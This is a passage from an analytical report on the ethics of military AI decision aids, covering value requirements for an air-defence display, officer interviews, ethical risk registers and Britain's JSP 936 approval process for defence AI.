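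To confirm an error rate of 1.1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 10,000 tracks that had all received this score and whose true identity was known. Giving the rate to one decimal place suggests it is accurate to within 0.05 points, which would take about 167,000 tracks to confirm. Simulated flights could supply that many tracks, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

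Rounding the figure into broad bands is not much better. Koch (2022) notes in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* that military reports already use "possibly" for less than 30 percent, "likely" for 30 to 90 percent and "probable" for anything higher. "Probable" would cover both a label that is wrong once in 11 times and one that is wrong once in 1,000. A display such as "wrong about 1 time in 90, in 3,000 tests" would give the officer a more precise error rate and show how much evidence supports it.

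The word "legitimate" is a bigger problem than the percentage. Sensor data may support calling a track a hostile drone, but whether shooting it down is lawful also depends on who might be hurt. Koch, drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, argues that some legal principles cannot currently be turned into an algorithm, such as proportionality, which requires weighing one thing against another. Rules with clear criteria, such as a no-fire zone, are easier to translate. Koch also warns that a probability threshold could imply that attacking two civilians in every 100 attacks is acceptable. The Gepard's screen should say "hostile drone" beside its percentage and leave the officer to judge whether the target is legitimate.

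### Does a countdown help the officer to judge?

Officers need to know how much time they have left to check, and a countdown shows them. Without it, a nervous officer may fire far too early, and a careful one may keep looking at the camera until the drone has passed. If the Gepard's guns reach 4 kilometres and the drone flies straight at it at 140 metres a second, the drone is within range for about 29 seconds. An officer who knows that can spend ten seconds on a second look.

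But a clock that runs down to the last useful moment for firing also makes firing look like the expected outcome. Designers could add a second countdown to something worth waiting for, such as the camera getting a clear picture in six seconds. If there are 20 seconds left to fire, the officer can see that waiting for the picture still leaves 14. The screen should also make clear that the Gepard will not fire if the firing countdown reaches zero without authorisation.

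The countdown can be wrong because a drone may turn or change speed. If the countdown shows too much time, a careful officer who uses all of it loses the chance to fire. Engineers will be tempted to subtract a few seconds as a safety margin, which leaves the officer less time to think.

An experiment could show whether the countdown improves decisions or hurries them. Officers could judge the same tracks with and without it, including some for which the software's advice is wrong. If the countdown raised the share of wrong recommendations they approve from 10 to 20 percent, a test with about 200 wrong recommendations for each version of the screen would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a suitable method, in which researchers used a controlled choice experiment followed by open questions to study how AI that interprets images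 affects moral decisions on the battlefield. Hofstetter and Verbovszky report no such test of the Gepard's display.

Their claim that such requirements make the ethics of an AI measurable is too strong. A system could meet all three requirements, with a correct probability, an accurate countdown and a working button, while the officer approved everything and human authorisation meant nothing. A requirement that trained officers refuse at least 90 percent of wrong recommendations within the time displayed would be closer to the underlying value, though someone would still have to justify the 90 percent threshold.

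### What ten German officers said

Hofstetter and Verbovszky took the values they used from interviews in 2022 with ten officers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The interviews were about *Innere Führung* (roughly "inner leadership"), the Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy, which treats soldiers as citizens in uniform who must judge for themselves whether an order is lawful and moral.

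All ten supported the use of AI and agreed that only the military leader who uses it is responsible for its use. One officer said that nobody could pass the responsibility back to a developer who had programmed the system five years earlier. The officer compared AI to a guided missile. Whoever launches it can no longer control it but still has to answer if it hits a civilian jet, "and rightly so".

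This strict view is admirable, but too simple when someone else has quietly lowered the threshold for calling an aircraft hostile. The officers seem to have sensed this, because they attached conditions. They wanted thorough and realistic training with the AI, and one called for standards on how often it may be wrong in a given scenario. They also wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it, and one officer thought a leader should not have to use an AI because somebody else says so.

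The officers would accept responsibility only if they were trained and free to refuse the AI, but the published requirements for the Gepard reflect neither condition. Freedom to refuse is especially hard to provide in an uncrewed tank, because there is no crew to take over when an officer switches off the AI. The officer would need a remote manual mode and enough practice to use it.

Some of the remarks could lead to requirements that engineers would be unlikely to think of. One officer imagined an AI decision that led to fewer deaths among the force's own people than a human decision would have, but left the families of the dead with nobody to talk to about it. For every deployment, a force could name an officer who must explain the decision to the families. Another officer hoped that AI would spare soldiers from making mistakes that would burden them for life.

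Several officers discussed the delay between the decision to deploy an autonomous system and its effect, and one said that tank soldiers like to see everything from the hatch. Hofstetter and Verbovszky attribute this discomfort to people's preference for decisions with quick results. They seem to miss a better reason, which is that the facts may change during the delay. The discomfort therefore supports a requirement that permission to fire should expire.

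Ten interviews can reveal concerns but cannot show how common they are, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky call the series non-representative. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, their unanimous support for AI would be compatible with support from only 69 percent of all officers. A random sample of ten would also have a 35 percent chance of missing a concern that one officer in ten holds.

The guiding question was not neutral either. It invited the officers to help create a "morally good Smart Comrade" that the Bundeswehr would willingly use and that would establish technology leadership. An officer who thought the Bundeswehr should not have such a system would have had to start by rejecting the question. Yvonne Hofstetter was also the value lead of GhostPlay, a military AI project to which the institute behind the study belongs. She founded 21strategies, the company whose interview records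 the study cites. An independent interviewer might have asked more about reasons not to build the system, though these ties do not make the quotations unreliable.

### Letting soldiers try the advice

People often discover what worries them about a system only when they use it. The Ethical AI Demonstrator is a simulation built on that idea for the Future Combat Air System, a French, German and Spanish programme to combine crewed jets with drones. Koch, chief scientist of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, proposed the design. A working group of engineers, officers and others decided in April 2021 to build it and was discussing version 2.0 by March 2023.

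The scenario is an attack on air defences. The soldier operates the sensors of a drone flying ahead of the main force and looks for SA-22 vehicles, which carry Russian anti-aircraft missiles and guns. Koch and Grohs (2023), in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, explain that this is difficult because a tarpaulin may cover the weapons, many civilian and friendly lorries look similar, and some SA-22s are mounted on German-made trucks.

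The software highlights objects and shows a confidence level for each. In Koch's design, the soldier can open a dialogue that shows an enlarged image, the features that led to the label and which sensor was decisive. The dialogue can also check the simpler rules of engagement. Soldiers do the task with and without AI, so the demonstrator could in principle measure how much the advice helps or misleads them, but no such results appear to be public. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, a paper on the finished simulation, presents it as a contribution to discussion.

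The dialogues are much better suited to judgement than a percentage and a button, but the task may discourage soldiers from using them. In the plan presented in FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), the operator has to assess as many tracks as possible in a limited time. With 60 tracks and five minutes, a soldier who spent ten seconds on each dialogue could check only half of them. This time pressure may be realistic, in which case it is worth measuring what soldiers skip.

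People can also expect too much of explanations. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) applies ethical principles to a similar assistant, which shows confidence figures and heatmaps of the image regions behind each result. The paper concludes that users can therefore understand the support they receive and take responsibility for their decisions. But a heatmap only shows which parts of the image the model relied on. If it highlights the back of a lorry, the user still can't tell from it whether there is a missile launcher under the tarpaulin.

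Koch and Grohs ask on one of their slides whether the demonstrator could be used to elicit values. It could do so quite well if somebody interviewed soldiers straight after they had approved a wrong target, because they would be talking about a mistake they had just made rather than about AI in general.

### Asking Australians

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s, before IEEE 7000. Researchers using this approach move back and forth between clarifying the values at stake, studying the people affected and examining the technology. The approach has produced more than 200 case studies, but Spiekermann and Winkler complain that it offers no strict procedure that a company could follow.

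An Australian project applied value sensitive design to military systems. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*. They held seven interviews and then a two-hour online session with 17 people, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists. The participants were anonymous, which made it easier to disagree with senior people. The participants named 51 values, but they could draw on a list of examples, which may have influenced their answers, a problem IEEE 7000 is meant to avoid.

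The group was good at turning values into features. For a drone that drops bombs, it suggested alerting a person before an attack, keeping a log of decisions, releasing videos to outside reviewers and naming a person to answer for the outcome. It also identified a conflict between requiring human approval and responding quickly.

The researchers then put some of these choices to the public through participatory value evaluation, a survey method in which people must choose within a limited budget. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,980 Australians in spring 2023. Asked directly, 54 percent supported technology that can detect and strike a target autonomously and 33 percent did not. However, most of those who did not support it, 25 percent of all respondents, would accept it if it did the job better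 than humans.

The participants then designed a minesweeping submarine and a bomb-dropping drone, on a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the options. Only 28 percent bought "human-assisted decision making" for the drone, while 40 percent bought video recordings of the bombing and 39 percent an emergency communication system. For the submarine, 31 percent chose full autonomy, 61 percent wanted it to ask a human for permission when it was less than 99 percent certain, and about 7 percent wanted it to always ask.

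These figures show what people bought at the prices the researchers set, not that 72 percent of Australians oppose human control of armed drones. More people might have chosen human control at a lower price. The participants' written reasons are at least as informative. The researchers had included video to represent accountability, but many people wanted it to check what the drone had hit or to improve the drone. People who chose human control were mostly worried about mistakes. Some of them might stop demanding it if software made fewer mistakes than people, but someone who cares about dignity would not.

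| Method | Who took part | What it is best at finding | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German interviews | 10 officers | The conditions on which officers accept responsibility | Civilians |
| Ethical AI Demonstrator | Soldiers in a simulation | Problems that people notice only in use | Civilians |
| Australian group session | 17 people, many of them specialists | A wide range of values and possible features | Serving Australian forces, people abroad |
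| Australian survey | 1,980 residents | Priorities when money is limited | People abroad |

These methods complement one another. A ministry buying an air defence system could use interviews and a simulation to identify ethical concerns, and a survey to learn which of them the public would pay to address.

### People left out and values that resist measurement

None of this work consulted civilians under fire. The Australian researchers recognised citizens of hostile countries and serving soldiers as stakeholders, but left both out because getting ethics approval would have taken longer than their funding allowed. Hofstetter and Verbovszky say that using a Gepard in combat would affect civilians and opposing governments, among others, but they interviewed only officers. A register made this way can look complete even though it lacks input from the people most likely to be killed.

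Armed forces could consult survivors of earlier attacks, refugees and humanitarian organisations as imperfect substitutes for an enemy's population, even if they cannot invite that population to a workshop. This difficulty is a weaker excuse in air defence than in air strikes, because many of the people at risk live in areas the force protects. A ministry can ask suburban residents about falling wreckage, and airline pilots about missile batteries near their routes.

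Another objection is that turning a concern about dignity into a countdown replaces it with a different problem. Engineers improve what they can measure, and a team with a fixed deadline will prefer building a display to working on a question it cannot settle. The best reply is that a requirement does not have to be a number on a screen. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that some requirements are purely organisational, such as hiring enough staff to answer the fashion shop's customers. For the Gepard, a requirement could be that before each deployment a named commander decides how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable and records the reasons. An auditor can check whether the commander did this, but not whether the decision was wise.

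The standard draws on Max Scheler, a German philosopher who held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks of them. Hofstetter and Verbovszky say this makes the method valid across cultures. Many philosophers would disagree, but the method's steps do not depend on Scheler's view, because someone who thinks values are human inventions can still ask who would be harmed and write down the answer.

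### A civilian standard for weapons

According to Hofstetter and Verbovszky, IEEE 7000 was written mainly with consumer technology in mind, and a vote among members of the standards body on whether it should apply to defence systems was very close. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) record that a speaker at the working group on the Future Combat Air System also gave reasons why the standard might not fully apply to the programme, but do not list them.

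IEEE 7000 is difficult to apply to weapons for several reasons. The first ranking criterion requires the people a system affects to agree that it is good for society, but those a weapon is meant to harm are unlikely to agree. The standard also relies on an open project culture and on suppliers who give access to their systems, while military programmes keep secrets even from their partners. It works best early in a project, and the Gepard is a decades-old tank. In the telemedicine study, managers were reluctant to change a business plan that was already fixed. A certificate under the standard covers a single system, so it is unclear whether it would remain valid after an update to the AI model.

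Hofstetter and Verbovszky reply that the standard applies fully to defence, and that a state needs lawful and ethical technology more than a company does because the constitution binds it more tightly. This is a good argument for using a method of this kind, though not necessarily this one. A modified version could keep the useful parts, such as the value register and the search for threats, and let reviewers with security clearance represent people who cannot take part.

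No armed force appears to have published a complete IEEE 7000 analysis of an air defence system since 2024. The closest successor to the demonstrator is Fraunhofer's *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, a research programme that aims for "ethical and legal compliance by design". Its public description mentions neither the standard nor the demonstrator. In February 2026, ISO, IEC and IEEE issued a new edition of *Systems and software engineering* (2026), on systems engineering in defence programmes. It belongs to the same series as the international version of IEEE 7000, so a ministry could reasonably ask a contractor to use both.

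Ministries face little legal pressure to do this. Hofstetter and Verbovszky expected the EU's AI Act to influence the priorities for military AI, but the final act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The German defence ministry's (BMVg) AI framework includes a risk management process and, as an attachment, a January 2025 statement on the scope of that exemption. For a purely military system such as the Smart Gepard, ethical value requirements would therefore be binding mainly if the ministry wrote them into the contract.

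## Recording ethical risks and assigning them to people

A contract can require a company to build an authorisation button, but it does not ensure that anyone will notice when officers start pressing it out of habit. Someone has to know that watching for this is their job. An ethical risk register can assign that job, because it is a table that lists each identified ethical risk with a treatment and a named owner.

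Statements of principle do little by themselves. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, cite a study of software developers and students in which reading a code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to their answers. Blanchard and colleagues knew of only three methods that defence organisations had published for putting AI principles into practice. Two are American, and the third, from Australia, includes a table that assigns each risk to a person.

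### The Australian method

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) presents the results of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019. The 104 people who attended came from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, arms companies, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. On an online platform, 56 of them proposed statements about military AI, voted on them and added evidence. The organisers kept statements that more than 80 percent of voters agreed with, if they also had enough contributors and evidence. After further consultation, they sorted the results into 20 topics under five "facets".

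An 80 percent rule helps identify common ground, but it excludes concerns held by only a minority, which a risk register also needs to include. The document records the participants' views, not official Australian policy.

| Facet | Its question | Some of its topics | Illustrative question for an air defence aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education, command | Does the commander know when the labels tend to be wrong? |
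| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Human factors, confidence | Does the screen show that a drone is of a type the model has never met? |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Supply chain, test and evaluation | Has anyone tested the model since its last update? |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation | Does the aid warn about medical helicopters? |
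| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explainability, accountability | Could an inquiry find out who changed the threshold? |

Devitt and colleagues found no equivalent of the law facet in the civilian and American frameworks they compared with theirs. One idea under this facet is "minimally just" AI, software that only prevents clearly forbidden attacks. Their example is a surface-to-air missile that would not hit an airliner like Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The software would have to recognise the airliner, and most mistaken shootdowns happen because that recognition fails. It would therefore help most if the missile had evidence that the battery lacked, for instance from its own seeker.

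The method has three tools. The first is a checklist that the project team uses to describe the system. The team records the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators, what protects it against misuse and which ethical frameworks the team is using. The team also has to employ suitable experts and test the system.

The ethical risk matrix is a task list in which the team records, for each activity, the ethical issue, the risk if nobody deals with it, the planned actions, a timeline, the expected outcome, the person responsible and the current status.

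For larger programmes, the contractor also writes a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan. It lists the contractor's legal and ethical experts and the design milestones at which tests will take place, and describes how the contractor will supervise its subcontractors. The defence ministry can use the plan to follow progress and prepare its own legal review of the weapon. The published version is a draft for comment.

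A project needs this plan if its ethical risk assessment is "above a certain threshold", but Devitt and colleagues give no figure, and the matrix has no scoring scale for calculating one. Two managers could rate the same system differently, and a contractor would save work if the rating were low. A ministry could avoid the problem by requiring the plan for any decision aid whose mistakes could lead a crew to fire at people.

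### One row of a register

The method's sample row concerns unjust bias in an algorithm. The risk is "High", the owner is "Stakeholder #1" and the work is "50% complete". The expected outcome is a lower risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in".

The row is only a template, but it shows a flaw in the design, which is that the risk column covers only danger to the project's objectives. A display that arrives six months late seriously endangers a four-year project, while a mistake that destroys an airliner once in twenty years will probably never affect it. A ministry could fix this by making the safety of bystanders one of the objectives, or by changing the column.

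The row below is an example for an imaginary air defence aid. It adds the cause, the people harmed, the likelihood and the evidence that would justify closing the risk.

| Field | Entry (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Risk | Operators accept "hostile" labels without checking them |
| Cause | The labels have been right for months, drills reward speed, and the camera picture takes eight seconds to open |
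| Those harmed | People aboard airliners and friendly aircraft, people under the wreckage, and operators who take the blame |
| Likelihood | Crews accepted 18 of 60 wrong labels planted in exercises (30 percent); nobody yet knows how often the software mislabels an airliner |
| Treatment | Open the camera picture automatically beside each "hostile" label; plant wrong labels in monthly drills |
| Owner | The programme director, by name, who can order changes to the display and hold back the software |
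| Due date | 30 June 2027 |
| Evidence for closing | Crews accept at most 4 of 100 new planted errors at realistic speed, in a test that an outside assessor runs |
| Reopen if | The model, the threshold or the battery's mission changes |

The likelihood entry lists separately how often the software is wrong and how often crews let an error through, which a single word such as "medium" would combine. Sixty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the crews' rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20 to 43 percent. In the stricter closing test, if crews accept no more than 4 of 100 planted errors, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that they let through fewer than one error in ten.

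The risk is better assigned to the programme director, who can redesign the screen and ask the battery commander to change the drills. The commander seems the natural owner but cannot redesign the screen.

### Two trials of the method

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to an imagined command system that would let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles. They modelled it on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, which would normally need about 68 people.

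Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the prime minister's department, did the assessment alone in about eight weeks, with advice from government scientists. She used a modified checklist and worked through all 20 topics, but did not use the risk matrix or the contractor's plan.

The main findings were that the defence department as a whole needed a framework for deciding when operators and commanders are responsible for decisions made with AI, training to match that responsibility, and a policy on data. Gaetjens and colleagues did not have time to check thoroughly which of these already existed.

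The study's seven invented scenarios are more revealing than its general findings. In one, the system judges that a tired operator is overloaded, so it shows less information and begins to assign vehicles itself. Each assignment is routine, but together they leave the wrong vehicles in the wrong places, and several missions fail. A register with one row per risk could easily miss this, because no single assignment looks dangerous. An air defence aid that hid details from a busy officer would likewise raise the question of whether the officer could fairly be held responsible for firing.

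Another scenario involves harm to the force's own staff. An eye-tracking sensor wrongly classifies an operator's involuntary eye movements as inattention, and the operator loses a promotion to a colleague.

Nobody had tested the scenarios, and the study reports no changes to Allied IMPACT, which its developers never intended to deploy. The study produced a list of proposals, several of them for improving the method. Gaetjens and colleagues wanted definitions of terms such as "ethical risk", a guidebook for the tools, and a quick rating of each topic from 1 to 3 so that a small team could concentrate on the worst problems. They also suggested widening the law facet and treating data as a separate subject. They called the method comprehensive and effective, but one of them, Kate Devitt, was also its lead author.

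The other trial involved a real product, Athena AI, made by an Australian company of the same name. The system looks for people and objects that forces may not attack, such as civilians, the wounded, people surrendering and buildings with protected symbols. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study with the same main title as the method, describes how the team worked. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios of hard decisions. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then helped to write a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a risk matrix and checks at each project milestone whether each risk has been reduced, has been removed by a design choice or still needs watching.

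This process seems to have influenced the product. Users can see the software's confidence and the probability of blast damage, and developers can trace each model to its training data and test results. The team also concluded that operators need training in when to cross-check the software's output.

That training matters because the absence of a warning can mislead officers. Suppose that officers alone recognise 98 of every 100 civilians, and the software recognises 95. If both check independently, they miss one civilian in 1,000. But if officers come to treat everyone without a warning as a lawful target, they miss five in 100, compared with two in 100 without the software.

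Roberson and colleagues publish no error rates or rows of the matrix, so readers cannot tell which risks the team found or whether the treatments worked. The assessors were also close to the project. One worked for Athena AI, and two had helped to write the method. Some of the method's tools came from the Athena project, so it is unsurprising that they suited it. Government scientists were to evaluate Athena's performance separately, and their results would be better evidence.

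### Different risks in different settings

The Australian topics are the same for a system that orders uniforms and a missile battery, whereas the Dutch Military AI Responsibility Contextualization framework (MARC) makes the assessment depend on the military setting. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) combines five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict (peace, the "grey zone" between peace and war, and high-intensity war) into 75 contexts. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), the peer-reviewed article on MARC, presents the framework as an alternative to a single standard for every use.

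NATO's principles for responsible AI show why such a step is necessary. One of them requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and what is appropriate must depend on the setting. Meerveld and Lindelauf use transparency as an example. An underwater vehicle looking for mines has noisy data and little time, so its operators need to see the software's confidence level. A satellite operator often has hours or days to avoid a collision and can have the whole calculation audited.

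In MARC's terms, an air defence battery carries out defensive operations with physical force in the air domain. The constructed row would need a different treatment in each phase of conflict. In peacetime, the crew could hold fire until someone had looked at the camera image, but following that rule during a heavy missile attack could lead to many deaths.

However, MARC leaves out the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft, which was critical for the Patriot crews of 2003. Iraq in 2003 and a Ukrainian city during a mass raid both count as high-intensity war, but they call for different rules on automatic fire. An air defence assessment therefore also needs the expected mix of aircraft and the time available for each decision. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not claim that the boxes determine the answer, and none of their worked examples is about air defence.

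They also propose a database of military AI incidents, from minor sensor errors to lethal misfires, and structured discussions of each context among operators, engineers, lawyers and ethicists. The database is more valuable for a register because it could supply likelihoods that no single force has enough experience to estimate, though secrecy would be the main obstacle.

The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) similarly recommends a European repository of AI risks for defence and a common framework for managing them. Its procurement section includes a risk assessment, with an example of how to evaluate the risk that remains after treatment. Its ethics chapter covers value-based engineering, and Yvonne Hofstetter, who co-wrote the Smart Gepard study, is one of the paper's 16 listed authors. Ten of the 16 work for companies, most of them in the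 arms industry. The agency offers the paper as "food for thought", so its recommendations are not binding.

### Likelihood without data

If a team has never seen a particular failure, the honest entry for its likelihood is "unknown", with the name of the test that would provide an estimate, though the team will be tempted to write "very unlikely". Suppose that an aid labelled none of 300 airliners hostile in trials. Its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. If 200 airliners pass the battery each day, the aid could produce two false "hostile" labels a day.

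Scoring can also rank a grave risk below a minor one. Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. Shooting down an airliner might rate 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, for a score of 5, while wasting interceptors on birds might rate 4 and 2, for a score of 8. The team would then deal with the birds first. Multiplying treats the ratings as measurements, but a severity of 5 does not mean two and a half times as much harm as a severity of 2. It is safer to list every risk of killing civilians or friendly forces separately and assign each one a treatment, whatever its score.

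Blanchard and colleagues object more broadly to relying on numbers. Quantitative measures help predict how a system will perform, but they can lead people to focus on meeting the measure rather than on real-world harm. In the constructed row, crews might learn to spot planted errors because the trainers always plant the same kind, so the assessor should also talk to operators about how they decide.

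### Owners without power

Naming someone as the owner of a risk achieves little if that person has no budget, cannot change the cause and cannot delay the system. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether the accountability that operators and commanders carry matches their seniority, and the same question applies to everyone named in a risk register. A junior safety officer who "owns" the risk of false labels may only be able to send reminders, yet theirs will be the easiest name to find after an accident.

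Recording a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Testers knew about Patriot's misclassified tracks before 2003, and an analyst reportedly noted the changes at the Minab school site years before the strike, but in both cases no one who could have prevented the deaths acted on the information.

A reviewer can test a risk owner's authority by asking what will happen if the risk is not treated on time. If the only consequence is a new due date, the risk needs a more senior owner.

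### Conflicts between rows

Treatments for different risks can also work against each other. Suppose one owner addresses the risk of unchecked labels by making crews study the camera picture for eight seconds. In the earlier example, the officer had only 15 seconds to deal with five missiles arriving together, so the new rule would increase the risk of missiles getting through, which another owner might be responsible for. Each owner could report good progress while the defence as a whole got worse.

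Blanchard and colleagues compare AI principles with constitutional principles, which often conflict in particular cases and do not settle which should prevail. They want guidance to state how to set priorities. In their view, the Australian method does not do this because it lacks both a way to derive specific requirements from its facets and a process that makes the results repeatable. An ethical value requirement, such as a minimum rate at which crews catch wrong labels, could supply the first of these. A register could help with conflicts if each row listed the other rows its treatment affects and one senior person had to decide between them and record the reasons.

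### Choices that the guidance has to make

Blanchard and colleagues identify five choices that anyone writing such guidance must make, each with ethical consequences. One is how many stages to divide a system's life into. Teams overlook risks if there are too few stages and can't manage the reviews if there are too many. Based on the Australian case study, if one person needs eight weeks to examine 20 topics once, reviewing them at three stages would take about 24 weeks, and at twelve stages nearly two years. Later reviews would probably go faster, but a small project would still start skipping them.

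A ministry can involve the people affected by consulting them and leaving the analysis to experts, or by letting them help reach the conclusions. The second option gives them more influence, but it becomes harder as the group grows and requires information that may be secret. Airline pilots could still help write the row on false labels without learning where the air-defence batteries are.

The guidance also has to specify the purpose of accountability, which can be to make people follow the rules, to make them explain their conduct, to let others examine it or to impose consequences. Checks before a system enters use are better at securing compliance, while assessments published afterwards do more for public trust. Listing a risk's owner in a table achieves none of these aims unless someone is responsible for questioning that owner.

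A force's own auditors can see more of the system than outside auditors can, but outsiders are freer to criticise it. For the constructed row, an outside assessor with security clearance would be worth some delay, because the programme director has an interest in closing the risk on time.

The last choice is how much to reveal about the software and the decisions that shaped it. Blanchard and colleagues sensibly suggest that if a ministry has to keep details secret, it should publish its criteria for deciding what to withhold.

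The paper leaves most of these choices to each organisation, so it is more useful as a list of questions to settle than as a set of answers. It also warns that without a culture that takes ethics seriously, people will treat any such procedure as a formality. The British defence ministry sponsored the research, though the conclusions are unflattering to defence organisations.

### What a register can still achieve

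Even a crude register makes some omissions easy to see. A blank in the owner column shows that nobody is dealing with a risk, and "unknown" in the likelihood column shows which test to run next. When crews and officials leave, their successors can use the register to learn what worried them and why they chose a particular treatment.

Recording who accepted each risk can also make blame fairer. In the earlier airliner example, investigators could have learned from a signed entry for the lower threshold which officer had accepted that risk.

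A due date helps prevent harm from a serious risk only if someone with the authority to refuse the system will do so when the risk is still open on that date. If the decision aid enters service anyway, the risk's owner has little reason to resolve it on time, and the contractor has none.

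## Approval before a system enters service

An official can refuse an unsafe system only if an approval process covers it. Governments designed most of the older processes for weapons, so software that only gives advice is easy to miss. The aid in the airliner example is a trained model that labels tracks "hostile" and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. Britain's policy for all military AI would cover it, but in the United States it could enter service without going before the officials who approve autonomous weapons.

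### The British route

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out Britain's rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The software it covers includes decision support tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks, and software that recognises objects in reconnaissance images, according to the list reproduced in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Low-risk office software is out of scope. Older AI still in use has to comply only "in so far as is possible", which is a large allowance in air defence, where software can stay in service for decades.

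JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and thinks most concepts could eventually pass. The process therefore favours changing a system over refusing it.

A project team must assess ethical risk at the start, and again when a material change to the system's scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. The risk rating combines impact and likelihood, and determines whose approval is needed.

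| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which can delegate the decision |

The rating can understate the danger because it uses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. For a decision aid, the main safeguard is usually the operator. In the airliner example, the lower threshold produced an average of 0.9 false "hostile" labels on airliners in 90 days. If operators accept 10 percent of the wrong labels, the average number of airliners shot down is 0.09. If they accept 30 percent, as the crews in the constructed risk register did, it is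 0.27. A team that assumes 10 percent when the true rate is 30 percent could therefore report a third of the real risk and send the project to a more junior approver. The ministry could prevent this by counting human checks only at the success rate measured in trials.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer must ensure that every AI project has proper assurance and that somebody manages any trade-off between ethics and military effectiveness. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Executive boards send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

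JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that large or risky projects have an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism. It uses "should" for these measures and "must" for duties. It also only recommends that teams identify what other sources of information exist when AI advises an operator, although doing so would help operators a great deal.

JSP 936 prohibits the ministry from adopting AI if the problems of assuring it present too much risk. It also requires that a system in use that behaves outside acceptable bounds be withdrawn until someone at the right level has reviewed it, but it does not name who can order the withdrawal. A battery commander who suspects that the system's labels are wrong needs to know whether he or she may switch them off, and what the crew should use in the meantime.

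### The discussion cards

Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, helped create discussion cards that show how a team might begin an assessment. One card in *Case Studies* concerns a system that recommends battlefield decisions to commanders and frees several staff officers for other work. The imaginary team looks up similar tools in a Dstl library, answers a short set of questions (what, why, who, where and how), lists the people the system could affect and works through a question sheet for each of the ministry's ethical principles. It then writes best- and worst-case scenarios. In the worst case, a commander under time pressure follows the system's advice to launch a strike, and civilians die because the data about their movements were flawed.

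The team responds by proposing a better design, in which the system would show uncertainty, offer alternatives, quantify the risks and leave every decision that seriously endangers civilians to a person. Independent assessors would help to monitor it in use. These safeguards are sensible, but the team never considers rejecting the system. The system's main benefit also has a drawback that the team overlooks, since the staff officers it replaces might have noticed the flawed data.

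The cards are training material and do not replace the formal risk assessment.

### Whether Britain applies its own rules

The cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, but the note sets no deadline for doing so. The policy is meant to be reviewed at least every two years. A review was due in November 2026, and no new edition appears to be public.

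Outside scrutiny has been limited. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February. Officials wanted to update the policy on responsible AI. Members asked them to consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI, to give people ways to disagree with the machine, and to hold meetings more often. According to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, the ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". Ministers have also exempted a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development from standard financial and procedural controls. It is unclear whether those exemptions extend to JSP 936.

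Officials have also discussed dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The declared policy has not changed so far. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that the minister Luke Pollard said in a parliamentary answer that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still provide for human involvement.

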